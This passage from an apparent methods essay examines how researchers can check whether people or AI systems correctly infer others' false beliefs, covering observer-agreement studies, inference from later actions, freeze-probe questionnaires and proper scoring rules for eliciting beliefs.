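Doctors also misjudge what their patients believe about an illness, such as whether it is the patient's own fault or whether natural remedies would help. Even straight after a consultation, their guesses differ markedly from the patients' answers, and they tend to overestimate how much patients agree with them. On several of these beliefs, doctors judge better when the patient has asked more questions and voiced more concerns, so here too the improvement seems to come from hearing more from the person being judged.

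### What emotion labels show

Researchers have compared machines with both observers and targets most directly in the study of emotion. Emotion is only an analogue for belief, because feeling sad is not a claim that can be checked against something like a timetable. None of the figures below estimates how often people are right about each other's beliefs, but the studies do show how scores change when the target's label replaces the observer's as the correct answer.

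Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from the 123 people who wrote them. The writers marked which of 27 emotions they believed each of their own posts expressed, or marked it as neutral. Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the writer in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

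The researchers scored the labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of an annotator's labels that the writer also chose) and recall (the share of the writer's labels that the annotator found). A perfect score is 1. The annotators who resembled the writer scored 0.32, those who didn't scored 0.28, and the language models scored 0.40. The models and the annotators who resembled the writer both had a precision of 0.38, but the models' recall was 0.50, compared with 0.29 for those annotators.

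In this study, the models matched the writers' own labels better than the human annotators did. If an assessor had lacked those labels and used the annotators' answers as the key, the assessor would have counted some of the annotators' mistakes as the models' mistakes.

Models can also learn to match observers without learning much about targets. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips labelled by listeners, then tested them on other recordings that had been rated by both observers and the speakers themselves. They scored the models with the concordance correlation coefficient, which resembles an ordinary correlation but is also lower when a model gets the level or spread of the ratings wrong.

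In a set of unscripted monologues, observers' ratings of activation (how calm or excited the speaker was) had almost no relation to the speakers' own ratings, with agreement of −0.04. Agreement was higher for valence (how negative or positive the speaker felt), at 0.30. For activation, a model that worked from the audio scored 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.03 against speakers' ratings. For valence, a text model scored 0.64 against observers and about 0.31 against speakers. The models had learned to predict how a speaker comes across.

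The results were much better when speakers talked about things that mattered to them. One language model's valence scores reached 0.8 for the most significant monologues, while the models scored close to zero for the least significant ones. This pattern needs confirming, because the same language model also rated the monologues' significance and people checked only a tenth of those ratings. If it holds, an overall score can hide the difference between cases that observers judge well and cases in which they are nearly useless, and something similar could be true of beliefs.

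### A "ground truth" from better-informed observers

Some researchers try to improve the criterion by giving observers more information. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, studied recorded conversations from a search task. A searcher moved through a building looking for coloured boxes while a director elsewhere gave instructions using a deliberately incomplete map. The two could communicate only by talking.

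Two annotators read the transcripts of six conversations (1,142 utterances) and, after each utterance, recorded what the searcher and director believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Three language models did the same. The researchers then had annotators repeat the work with video from the searcher's head camera and the director's screen, and called the result "ground truth". They report 100 percent agreement between the annotators, but that figure is for the records after the annotators had resolved their differences together.

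Nobody asked the searcher or the director what they believed. The video shows where the searcher was and what was in front of the camera, which rules out many mistakes, but it can't show whether the searcher noticed a box or which room the searcher thought it was in. The director's beliefs are harder to infer, because someone with a faulty map is likely to have false ones. In one of the paper's examples, the video-based record lists the director as believing there is a pink box in room 3, while the transcript-based record lists a green one. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz treat the second as wrong "given the video evidence". But if the director's map showed a green box there, the transcript-based record could be a correct description of the director's false belief. The annotators could see the map, so they may well have inferred the director's beliefs correctly in such cases.

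The paper's "false beliefs" category could also mislead a reader, because it counts places where an annotator's record conflicts with the video-based one. Its low totals don't measure how often the searcher or the director was mistaken.

Another problem is that the scoring may have made the humans look worse than they were, as Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge. Language models compared the records and listed the discrepancies, and the researchers checked these lists by hand for one conversation. When o3-mini judged its own record, 88 percent of the discrepancies it listed were real. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the human record made without video, only 98 of the 187 discrepancies it listed (52 percent) were real.

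Annotators with video are probably a better standard than annotators without it, especially for questions about where things are. A score against their records still measures agreement with observers, so anyone who reports one should describe it as agreement with better-informed observers.

### Simple scenes and averaged judgments

Someone who relies on observer agreement could object that arguing couples are an unfair comparison. The student looking for lunch has a simple goal, and the observer can see everything he can see. Baker and colleagues suggested that people may be accurate in such settings, and none of the evidence here contradicts this. Observers do better when targets reveal more, and a person who walks round a building to look at a parking spot reveals a good deal. Viewers of the toy story would probably score above 20 percent on a real person in the same position. This is a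 reason to expect accuracy in simple scenes, but it can't be used to estimate accuracy on requests like the traveller's, where the observer sees one line of text and knows little about her day.

The other reply is that studies like the food-truck experiment average many people's ratings, and an average can be much more accurate than a typical individual. Whether it is depends on which errors the individuals make. Suppose each observer's rating is the truth plus an error that all the observers share and an error of his own. Averaging tends to cancel the individual errors, because they point in different directions, but leaves the shared error unchanged. If the shared error has variance σ²ₛ and the individual errors have variance σ²ₑ, the error of an average over *n* observers has variance σ²ₛ + σ²ₑ/*n*, so adding observers shrinks only the second term.

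Majority votes work in a similar way. If 15 observers each have an independent 70 percent chance of judging a request correctly, the majority will be right 95 percent of the time. But the traveller may know the new arrival time and want the 9:10 because a colleague will be on it. If none of the observers knows about the colleague, most will conclude that the traveller is thinking of the old timetable. If each has only a 30 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right 5 percent of the time, and the vote will make the wrong answer look more secure.

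The Interview Task gives some idea of how large the shared part of observers' errors can be. Long and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits the variance in these errors into several parts. Differences between items, meaning how far observers as a group missed on a particular question about a particular target, had a variance of 377. Differences between observers in how high or low they guessed overall had a variance of 8, and the remaining variance was 506. If we ignore some smaller terms, about 42 percent of the variance was shared. A single observer's errors would then have a standard deviation of about 30 points on the 100-point scale. Averaging the guesses of all 55 observers would reduce this to about 20, and averaging those of a million would reduce it only to 19.

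Some of that shared error may come from the targets' own ratings. If a candidate set the slider lower than she really felt, every observer who judged her correctly would appear to have guessed too high. The calculation therefore can't establish how biased the observers were, but it shows that averaging many observers' guesses can still give a result far from the target's own account.

Observers can make the same error for several reasons. They may all lack the same fact, as with the colleague on the train. They may assume that the target shares their beliefs, as doctors tend to do with patients, or rely on the same stereotype. Hodges and Kezer had 326 White American students infer the thoughts of men who had grown up in the Middle East, expecting students who relied more on stereotypes to do worse. Those students did better, perhaps because the stereotypes were less negative than expected.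 A stereotype helps when it fits the target, but when it doesn't, everyone who relies on it is likely to be wrong in the same direction.

Agreement among observers can't reveal an error they share, because a shared error makes them agree more. An assessor who has to use observers should get the targets' own answers for at least a sample of the cases and measure the gap between those answers and the observers' averaged judgments. If the gap is large and the observers agree with one another, recruiting more observers won't close it, but giving them information they lacked might.

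## Testing an attribution by later actions and task results

An assessor who can't ask the target what she believed can often still see what she did next. The assessor can then count the attribution as confirmed if the attributed belief correctly predicts her later actions, or if help based on it works. Records of later actions are easy to collect, and unlike a panel's ratings, they come from the target herself. But an action confirms an attribution only to the extent that she would have acted differently without the belief.

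### Which later actions count

Suppose a traveller asks for the 9:10 train, and there are only two possible explanations. Either she believes the old timetable, or she knows that the train arrives at 11:20 and accepts being late. The assistant gives the first explanation a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6. The traveller then books the 9:10. The booking is equally likely under both explanations, so the probability that she holds the false belief stays at 0.4.

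Next she orders a taxi to meet her at the station at 10:50. Someone who expects to arrive before eleven might well do that, say with probability 0.6. Someone who expects to arrive at 11:20 would rarely do it, say with probability 0.05. Bayes' rule now gives

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.27 = 0.89

The table compares four things she might do, starting from 0.4 each time. All the numbers are invented.

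| What she does | Probability if she believes the old timetable | Probability if she knows and accepts being late | Probability of the false belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the 9:10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Orders a taxi for 10:50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Sends the organiser no message | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Tells the organiser she will be late | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

How strongly an action supports the attribution depends only on the ratio between the two middle columns. A system that attributed the false belief could have correctly predicted the booking with 90 percent confidence, yet this would have been no evidence for the attribution. It would have been less sure about the taxi, but the taxi multiplies the odds of the false belief by 12.

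An overall accuracy score doesn't separate actions that depend on the person's belief from actions that don't. If nine out of ten of travellers' actions would be the same whichever timetable they had in mind, a system that was wrong about every traveller's belief could still predict nine out of ten actions. An assessor should therefore write down the rival explanations before looking at what people did next, estimate how probable each action is under each explanation, and score the system on the actions where the explanations disagree. Ideally, the estimates should come from travellers whose beliefs are already known.

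The list of rival explanations also has to be complete. Suppose we move 0.1 of the probability from the second explanation to a third, that she knows the new timetable and is sending a taxi for a colleague who arrives at 10:50. If the third explanation makes the taxi order as likely as the false belief does, the order raises the probability of the false belief to 0.74 rather than 0.89.

Successful help has the same weakness. The assistant might book her on the 8:10 instead and get her to the meeting on time, but that train would have got her there whatever she believed about the 9:10. Telling her the new arrival time and seeing whether she changes her booking would be more informative, because a traveller who already knew the time would have no new reason to change it. But a traveller who had no idea when the train arrived might also change her booking, so the test doesn't separate false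 belief from ignorance.

### Different beliefs and desires behind the same choice

Economists have long had this problem because they try to infer people's preferences from their choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the other player accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that people care about fairness.

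But suppose that a proposer with $10 cares only about money, and thinks the other player has a two-thirds chance of accepting $4 and is certain to accept $5. Offering $4 would earn him $4 on average (two-thirds of the $6 he would keep), and offering $5 would earn him $5. So he offers half, as a fair-minded proposer with the same expectations would. Manski works through six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations. Four of the six offer an even split, including some with each set of preferences.

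Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Ying and colleagues made the same assumption about their player in the forerunner of LaBToM. A researcher looking for false beliefs can't use this assumption, because it rules them out. It can also lead to mistakes about desires. Manski showed that if young people ignore their ability when they estimate what education will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the earnings.

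More behavioural data may not help. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. They model the person as a reward function *R*, which is what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases and errors, including any false beliefs. The observer knows only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The observer can therefore predict everything she does but cannot tell from her behaviour alone what she wants or which of her actions are mistakes.

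Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes things worse, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she always wants to do exactly what she is doing, so she never makes a mistake. And for any sensible account of her, there is an about equally simple one in which she wants the opposite of what she wants in the sensible one, and is consistently bad at getting it.

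In their more realistic example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds the other two tens. He has been betting as though he does. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks, given the odds, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he does have them. Both explanations predict the call, but they attribute opposite beliefs and desires to her.

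### Assumptions and observations that help

Armstrong and Mindermann say that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they can't get from behaviour alone. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. In the taxi example, an order for 10:50 also fits a traveller who knows the new arrival time and likes paying for taxis that nobody uses. We ignore that possibility because we assume that people don't want that, and the assumption is safe enough. Still, the result shows that a person's actions can never prove what she believed without assumptions about her.

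With such assumptions, it helps to see the person in different circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we could in practice tell what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand. We then know what she believes, so her play shows what she wants. To infer a belief, we need a situation where we already know the desire. Suppose the traveller has a job interview at 11:00 next week and must be on time, and she again asks for the 9:10. We can no longer plausibly explain her request by saying she accepts being late, so the false belief becomes much more likely.

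Comparing the two weeks assumes that her belief stayed the same, but she may have learned something in the meantime. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer what someone wants while that person is still learning how to get it. They prove that some inference methods have guarantees if the person's behaviour improves in specified ways, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. An assessor who pools a user's actions over several months relies on a similar assumption about how the user learns.

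Another option is to model particular errors instead of treating all errors as random. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this by inferring people's preferences together with specific planning biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This works only for errors the modeller thought to include.

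Manski's own solution is to stop relying on choices alone and ask people for their expectations, as probabilities.

### Task success in a landing game

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to infer people's mistaken beliefs about how a video game works. Most methods for learning what someone wants from her behaviour assume that she understands how her actions affect the world. Reddy and colleagues instead gave their program the player's goal and had it infer what she thought her actions would do.

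Like BToM, the method uses a softmax rule. The probability of action *a* in state *s* is proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q* is the value that the player expects from the action:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*V*(*s′*)]

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, *V* is the value of continuing from there, and γ discounts later rewards. The expectation uses *T*, the player's own idea of which state will follow. The program searches for the *T* that makes her actual moves most probable.

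Even when *R* is known, many versions of *T* fit equally well. If a player has only one target, a belief that every button takes her straight there would explain everything she does. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different known goals, so that a single set of beliefs must explain her behaviour in all of them. They also tried limiting the outcomes a player could be inferred to expect to those that some action could actually produce. In simulations with artificial players whose beliefs they had set, using more tasks made the inferred beliefs more accurate. The restriction helped when a player confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from place to place.

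They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine possible landing sites, each treated as a separate task. People crashed often, and the program found that their moves would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly. The researchers used this finding to build an assistant. Whenever a player pressed a key, the assistant calculated where she would expect the craft to go based on the slower game, then chose the action that came closest to taking it there in the real one.

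Each participant played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. They landed successfully much more often and crashed much less with the assistant. Their average agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Reddy and colleagues write that these improvements give them confidence in the inferred beliefs, but they acknowledge that the players' true beliefs are unknown.

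The results are stronger evidence that the assistant helps than that players hold false beliefs about the game's physics. A player who knew exactly how fast the game runs but couldn't react in time would also move like someone playing a slower game. The program chose among different settings of the game's physics, so it could represent slow reactions only as a mistake about physics or as random error. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest a similar alternative, that people may understand the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. The assistant would help these players too, because on average it made the craft 30 percent slower, which probably makes landing easier for anyone.

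A stronger test would have compared this assistant with one that slowed the craft by the same amount without using the inferred belief. If both had helped equally, the assistant's success would not have been evidence of what players believed. The researchers could also have asked players how fast they thought the game ran. Their questionnaire included "I intuitively understood the physics of the game", which players without assistance rated 4.58 out of 7, but agreement with that statement doesn't show what speed they had in mind.

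### Action prediction in wildfires

In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) trained a model on surveys of people who had lived through wildfires, including the Kincade fire in California and the Marshall fire in Colorado. The surveys record what residents saw and heard, what they did in response, and whether they evacuated. The model represents six beliefs, such as "my home would be damaged or destroyed" and "I might die". The model is never given the beliefs that residents reported. A language model interprets each situation, and training adjusts the six beliefs so that they help explain what residents did.

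With one language model, the system correctly predicted 84 percent of residents' immediate reactions, choosing among four options, and 92 percent of their final decisions to leave or stay. Asking the same model directly gave 28 and 69 percent. Judged by action prediction alone, the system would have done very well.

Chen and colleagues also checked the beliefs separately, which few studies of this kind do, by comparing them with residents' survey ratings. They used a rank correlation, which measures whether the model and the residents put people in the same order. The six correlations ranged from 0.18 for "I might die" to 0.41 for "my neighborhood would be damaged or destroyed". All are better than chance but much weaker than the action scores. Part of the gap may be because residents gave their ratings after the fire.

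One of the paper's side experiments demonstrates the identification problem most clearly. The model has no belief labels, and the actions alone don't determine whether a high value on a variable means that a resident fears for his home or that he doesn't, because the rest of the model can adapt to either meaning. Chen and colleagues prevent this ambiguity by tying each variable to the language model's understanding of "yes" and "no". When they removed that tie, all six correlations became negative, between −0.23 and −0.34. Residents whom the model rated as more worried tended to have reported less worry. The model still predicted 87 percent of immediate reactions, slightly more than before, and 86 percent of final decisions, so an assessor who saw only these scores could not have known that the beliefs were reversed.

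In another experiment, the researchers cut the model down to two beliefs. Its accuracy on immediate reactions fell from 84 to 62 percent, but the correlation for "I might die" rose from 0.18 to 0.33. When they instead removed an important part of the training objective, accuracy on reactions fell to 48 percent and all six belief correlations fell too. So learning to explain actions can bring a model's attributions closer to what people report believing, but not reliably enough to use either score in place of the other.

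Chen and colleagues also changed the model's belief variables by hand and found that its predictions changed, especially when it had been confident. This confirms that the model uses those variables to make predictions. They take it as confirmation that beliefs causally influence actions, but it doesn't show that the residents had those beliefs or acted on them.

### User impressions of a tidying robot

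A third measure of success is what users think of the system. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), 110 people took part in an online simulation of a robot tidying away a ball and a teddy bear. Participants first saw where the toys were. Then fog covered the scene, the toys swapped places, and the robot asked which one to pick up first.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four robots:

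- One went to the chosen place, told the participant that someone had moved the toys, and asked what to do next.
- One mentioned the swap but carried on without asking.
- One followed the participant's choice without mentioning the swap.
- One ignored the choice and didn't mention the swap either.

Afterwards, participants used seven-point scales to rate the robot on several points, including how well it had understood them and how much it had helped them understand changes in the environment. The researchers combined four of these ratings into a score for perceived theory of mind. The first robot scored significantly higher than the two that did not mention the swap, but not significantly higher than the second robot. Participants trusted the second robot most.

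Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that a robot that takes people's beliefs and desires into account "mitigates false beliefs". It may, since telling someone that her toys have moved is a sensible way to correct her, but the study measured how participants felt about the robot. The robot followed a script for each condition, so one that told everyone about the swap, without inferring anything about them, could have earned the same ratings.

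The researchers built a BToM-style model to track what users believe and demonstrated it on two example interactions. In one, the user asks for the ball, the robot tells her the toys have been swapped, and she tells it to pick up the toy in front of it anyway. The model infers that she still believes that toy is the ball. But she might have believed the robot and not minded which toy it tidied first.

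The researchers could have distinguished these possibilities by asking participants directly. They asked where the toys were only before the fog came down, to check that participants were paying attention. Asking again just before the robot spoke would have shown who held the false belief, and asking afterwards would have shown whether the robot had corrected it.

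## Asking people what they believe

The obvious way to find out whether the traveller expected the 9:10 to arrive before eleven is to ask her. Her answer is an elicited belief, and the assessor can use it as the criterion instead of observers' opinions or her later actions. She knows things about herself that observers have to guess, and she can report what she expects without anyone having to work out what she wants. *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) surveys the methods economists use in the laboratory and concludes that elicited beliefs are meaningful despite some problems. Those problems matter more when the belief is false, because a mistaken person may start to doubt her belief as soon as someone asks about it.

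### Designing the question

The assessor first has to choose which belief to ask about. "Did you know the timetable has changed?" and "When do you expect the 9:10 to arrive?" are about different beliefs, and a traveller who missed a notice of the change could still have heard the new arrival time from a colleague.

A survey can easily produce a label for something other than the intended belief. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared people's tweets about Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and vaccines with the same people's survey answers. They counted a respondent as against masks if she said that masks don't work or that she wasn't following the advice to wear one. Someone who thinks masks work but refuses to wear one has no false belief about masks, though the label may be a fair description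 of her stance. For lockdowns, they combined four questions about different restrictions, and a respondent who approved of all four, but not strongly, was counted as neutral.

The best time to ask the traveller what she believes is after she has sent her request and before the assistant replies. If the assessor waits until the traveller has seen the new arrival time, she may say she knew it all along, either to save face or because she no longer remembers what she expected.

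The response format can also change the label, even when the belief stays the same. The table shows invented answers from three travellers, with the label each answer would get. For probabilities, the assessor counts 75 percent or more as belief, the threshold that LaBToM used for "believes".

| Traveller | "When does it get in?" | "Before or after eleven?" | "How likely is it to arrive before eleven?" |
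|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of the old time | "10:50" (false belief) | "Before" (false belief) | 95% (false belief) |
| Suspects a change | "10:50, I think" (false belief) | "Before" (false belief) | 60% (unsure) |
| Never thought about it | "No idea" (ignorant) | "Before" (false belief) | 50% (unsure) |

The forced choice makes all three travellers look mistaken, because the third has no way to say she doesn't know. Adding a "don't know" option fixes that, although some people will pick it to save effort.

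Asking for a probability preserves the difference between the first two travellers, but an answer of 50 percent can mean two things. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) compares a coin toss with a football match. Fifty percent is the only sensible answer for a fair coin, but for the match it may be one of many numbers that would have seemed reasonable, and the same person might say 60 or 33 percent after thinking again.

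The open question gives the traveller the fewest hints, but somebody has to interpret her reply. If she writes "in good time, I hope", the person coding her answer has to infer what she believes, as an observer would. It makes sense to ask the open question before the probability question, because the probability question tells her that eleven o'clock matters.

The last choice is whether to pay people according to their answers, which needs some mathematics and comes after the studies below.

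### Stopping the task to ask

Researchers who study how people work with machines have a standard method for asking people what they believe during a task. Mica Endsley introduced it in 1988 as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The researcher pauses the task from time to time, asks the person about its current state, and then lets it continue. Each pause is called a freeze probe. The questions can be about where things are, what that means for the task, or what will happen next. In a simulation, the researcher also knows the true state at that instant, so one answer shows both what the person believes and whether the belief is true. The researcher should hide the display during the pause so that the person can't read the answer off it.

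Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, used this method in a cooking game. A person and a robot made soups together in a small kitchen, and the person could see only the area in front of her. Every 30 seconds the game paused and she answered two multiple-choice questions, such as how many more soups the team could make. The researchers recruited 42 people and analysed the answers of 30, leaving out those who got every question wrong or cooked no soup in one of the four kitchens.

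Afterwards, two models predicted each player's answers. Both started from a record of everything that had come into the player's view, on the assumption that she noticed and remembered all of it. One model applied handwritten rules to this record, and the other passed it to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. On a poster about the study, Kolb and Feigh reported that the players' answers were about 60 to 80 percent accurate and the models' predictions of those answers were about 50 to 75 percent accurate.

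This study compares the models' predictions with the targets' own answers, which few of the studies discussed so far can do. However, a system that assumes the players are always right would predict the true answer every time, and so match 60 to 80 percent of the players' answers without identifying a single false belief. The models did no better than that. Kolb and Feigh report that the models' scores for predicting players' answers were almost identical to the players' own scores against the truth. They explain that when something changed in the kitchen, players usually saw it soon afterwards, so the models had few occasions to attribute a false belief. The players still made many mistakes, apparently because they hadn't noticed or remembered what they saw, which the models could not represent.

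An assessor who uses this design should therefore report the system's score separately for the questions people got wrong. Even then, some wrong answers will be guesses by people who had no belief either way.

In *MINDCRAFT*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) had two people work together in the building game Minecraft to make a particular material by mining and combining blocks. Each player had only part of the recipe and only some of the tools, so they had to share what they knew by typing messages. Every 75 seconds, the game paused and both players answered three questions about which steps were finished, who knew how to make what, and what each player was making now. The questions were paired, so while one player answered "Have you created Blue Wool?", the other answered "Has the other player made Blue Wool until now?"

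The researchers collected 100 games from 29 people, then trained models to take one player's place and predict the partner's answers. They scored the predictions with F1, averaged over the possible answers.

| Question | Possible answers | Best model's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Has the partner finished this step? | Yes, maybe, no | 0.54 |
| Does the partner know how to make this? | Yes, maybe, no | 0.49 |
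| What is the partner making now? | 21 materials | 0.09 |

Bara and colleagues point out that most earlier work had outsiders label the players' mental states afterwards. Their own labels come from the players themselves, which is a clear improvement, but their choice of propositions limits what the scores show about false beliefs. Players usually know whether they have made blue wool themselves, so a model could predict those answers by tracking what happened in the game. Most of the false beliefs occur when a player thinks his partner has made something that she hasn't. Players' answers about finished steps disagreed about 20 percent of the time. Since the researchers also logged the whole game, someone could use these disagreements to build a test of only false beliefs.

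### What people write and what they answer

Freeze probes work when the researcher controls the task. The study by Joseph and colleagues is closer to checking an assistant that reads messages, although they studied opinions, which can't be false in the way a belief about a train can. They had survey answers from people who had also volunteered their Twitter names. Five of the researchers read 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of these people and judged from each tweet whether the writer was for, against or neutral. They then compared these judgments with the writers' survey answers.

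When the readers thought that someone supported Trump or opposed masks, vaccines or lockdowns, the person's survey answer matched more than 90 percent of the time, leaving aside people who gave neutral answers. The readers were less accurate when they judged that someone held the opposing view. Around 30 percent of the people they judged to be in favour of masks or vaccines had said the opposite in the survey, as had around 25 percent of those they judged to be against Trump. They almost never recognised neutral people, partly because people tend to tweet about a subject once they have made up their minds.

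Some of these people had changed their views. Many of the vaccine tweets were by people announcing that they had just been vaccinated, often months after they had answered the survey. But changes of view can't explain all the mismatches, because people's answers in different rounds of the survey matched each other more often than they matched the tweets, even when the time between them was the same.

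Joseph and colleagues suggest that people also say different things in different places. Twitter users lean to the left, and when tweets and survey answers disagreed, the tweets consistently made their writers look more liberal. A Trump supporter might well keep quiet about his support on Twitter. If so, the tweets are misleading and the survey is right. But people can also be insincere in surveys. A voter who knows that unemployment fell under a president he dislikes may say that it rose, to support his side. A system that correctly inferred his belief would then be marked wrong. Joseph and colleagues therefore decline to call either source the better measure.

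Privacy should make people more candid, since an answer that nobody else will see has less value as a public statement. But privacy is hard to provide because the assessor has to link each answer to the behaviour the system based its inference on. Joseph and colleagues labelled all the tweets themselves because they did not think they could anonymise them well enough to show to paid annotators, and they could not release the survey data for others to check.

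### Paying for honest answers

The assessor can also give the traveller a financial reason to be honest. Nobody can look inside her head to check what she believes, so the assessor pays her using a scoring rule, which bases the payment on how her stated probability compares with the facts about the train. The rule is called proper if she expects to earn the most by stating the probability she really holds.

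Many rules that look fair are not proper. Suppose the assessor pays a person $10 times the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. If she is 80 percent confident that the train arrives before eleven and says so, she expects to earn 0.8 × $8 + 0.2 × $2 = $6.80. If she claims to be certain, she expects to earn 0.8 × $10 = $8, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The quadratic rule removes this temptation by subtracting the square of the error. If *q* is her report and *x* is 1 when the train arrives before eleven and 0 when it doesn't, it pays

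$10 × [1 − (*q* − *x*)²]

The table shows what she can expect if her real confidence is 80 percent.

| Report | Payment if it arrives before eleven | Payment if it arrives later | What she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $8.30 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $8.30 |
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

If *p* is her real confidence and *q* is the confidence she reports, her expected payment is $10 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²]. She controls only the last term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The train in fact arrives at 11:20, so she will earn only $3.60 by answering honestly, but she doesn't know that, and reporting 80 percent still maximizes the payment she expects.

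The formula also gives the average amount a person forgoes by misreporting a belief. With $10 at stake, the voter who is 20 percent confident that unemployment rose but reports 80 percent gives up $3.60, which might persuade him to be honest. But misreporting by ten percentage points costs him only 10 cents, so the rule discourages large lies much more than small ones.

It also works only for propositions whose truth the assessor can establish, so it can't reward the traveller for honestly saying what she would have booked had she known. It gives her a reason to look up the timetable before answering, which would destroy the belief the assessor is trying to measure. And someone who dislikes risk may prefer to report 70 percent, because that narrows the gap between the two payments at a cost of only 10 cents.

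Economists developed the binarized scoring rule to deal with risk. It uses the same formula to set the chance of winning a fixed prize, rather than the size of a payment. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should then answer honestly, whatever her attitude to risk.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people report their beliefs honestly when honesty gives them the best chance of a prize. They told students the chance that a computer would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, for example eight in ten, and then asked how likely the red urn was. The right answer was the number the students had just heard. All the students were told that honest answers would give them the best chance of winning $8. Some also saw exactly how each answer would affect that chance.

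Those who saw the details gave a false answer 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for those who did not. The difference was largest when the true chance was not 50 percent, at 52.8 versus 20.3 percent. In these cases, more than half of the false answers from people who saw the details lay between the true number and 50 percent. When the chance of red is eight in ten, reporting 70 percent instead raises the chance of winning from 36 to 51 percent if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 96 to 91 percent if it is red. That looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue. One student wrote that they mostly stuck to 50–50 because it gave a 75 percent chance of winning whichever urn it was.

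People can also work this out from experience. Another group started without the details but saw after each round the chances their answers had earned. Their rate of false answers rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

This pull could easily change the labels in a validation study. If a traveller who is 80 percent sure of the old time reports 70 percent, she falls below the 75 percent threshold and the assessor records her as unsure. A system that correctly attributed the false belief to her would then get no credit. Danz and colleagues showed that the effect is large enough to change a research finding. They repeated a well-known study of gender and competition without explaining the payment details and found, like the original researchers, that men were more overconfident than women. When they explained the details, the difference disappeared.

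The simplest remedy is to tell people that honest answers pay best and offer the details afterwards to anyone who wants them. In the group not given the details, only one of the 60 students asked for them. Participants have to take the assessor's word that honesty pays best, and their answers are still quite noisy. About one in five was wrong even when the students only had to repeat a number.

### When asking changes the belief

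Reactivity is a change in a person's thinking or behaviour caused by the measurement. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, looked for it in a game that pairs of students played 36 times. One player chose "up" or "down" and the other "left" or "right". The first player won $3.80 if the choices were up and left, and 20 cents if they were down and right. In the other two cases, the second player won 20 cents. The $3.80 prize draws the first player to "up", but the second player can prevent that win by choosing "right".

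Before each round, people in some pairs stated how likely their partners were to make each choice, and earned up to 10 cents for accuracy under a quadratic rule. Others guessed what their partners would do, without payment, and a third group answered no questions.

The paid question changed how the first players behaved. Rutström and Wilcox estimated from the moves what these players expected at the start. Those who answered no questions played as though their partners had a 0.89 probability of choosing "left", but only 40 percent of the partners did so in the first round. Those who answered the paid question played as though the probability was 0.45, and 35 percent of their partners chose "left". The players who answered no questions took perhaps twenty rounds to become as accurate as the others were at the start.

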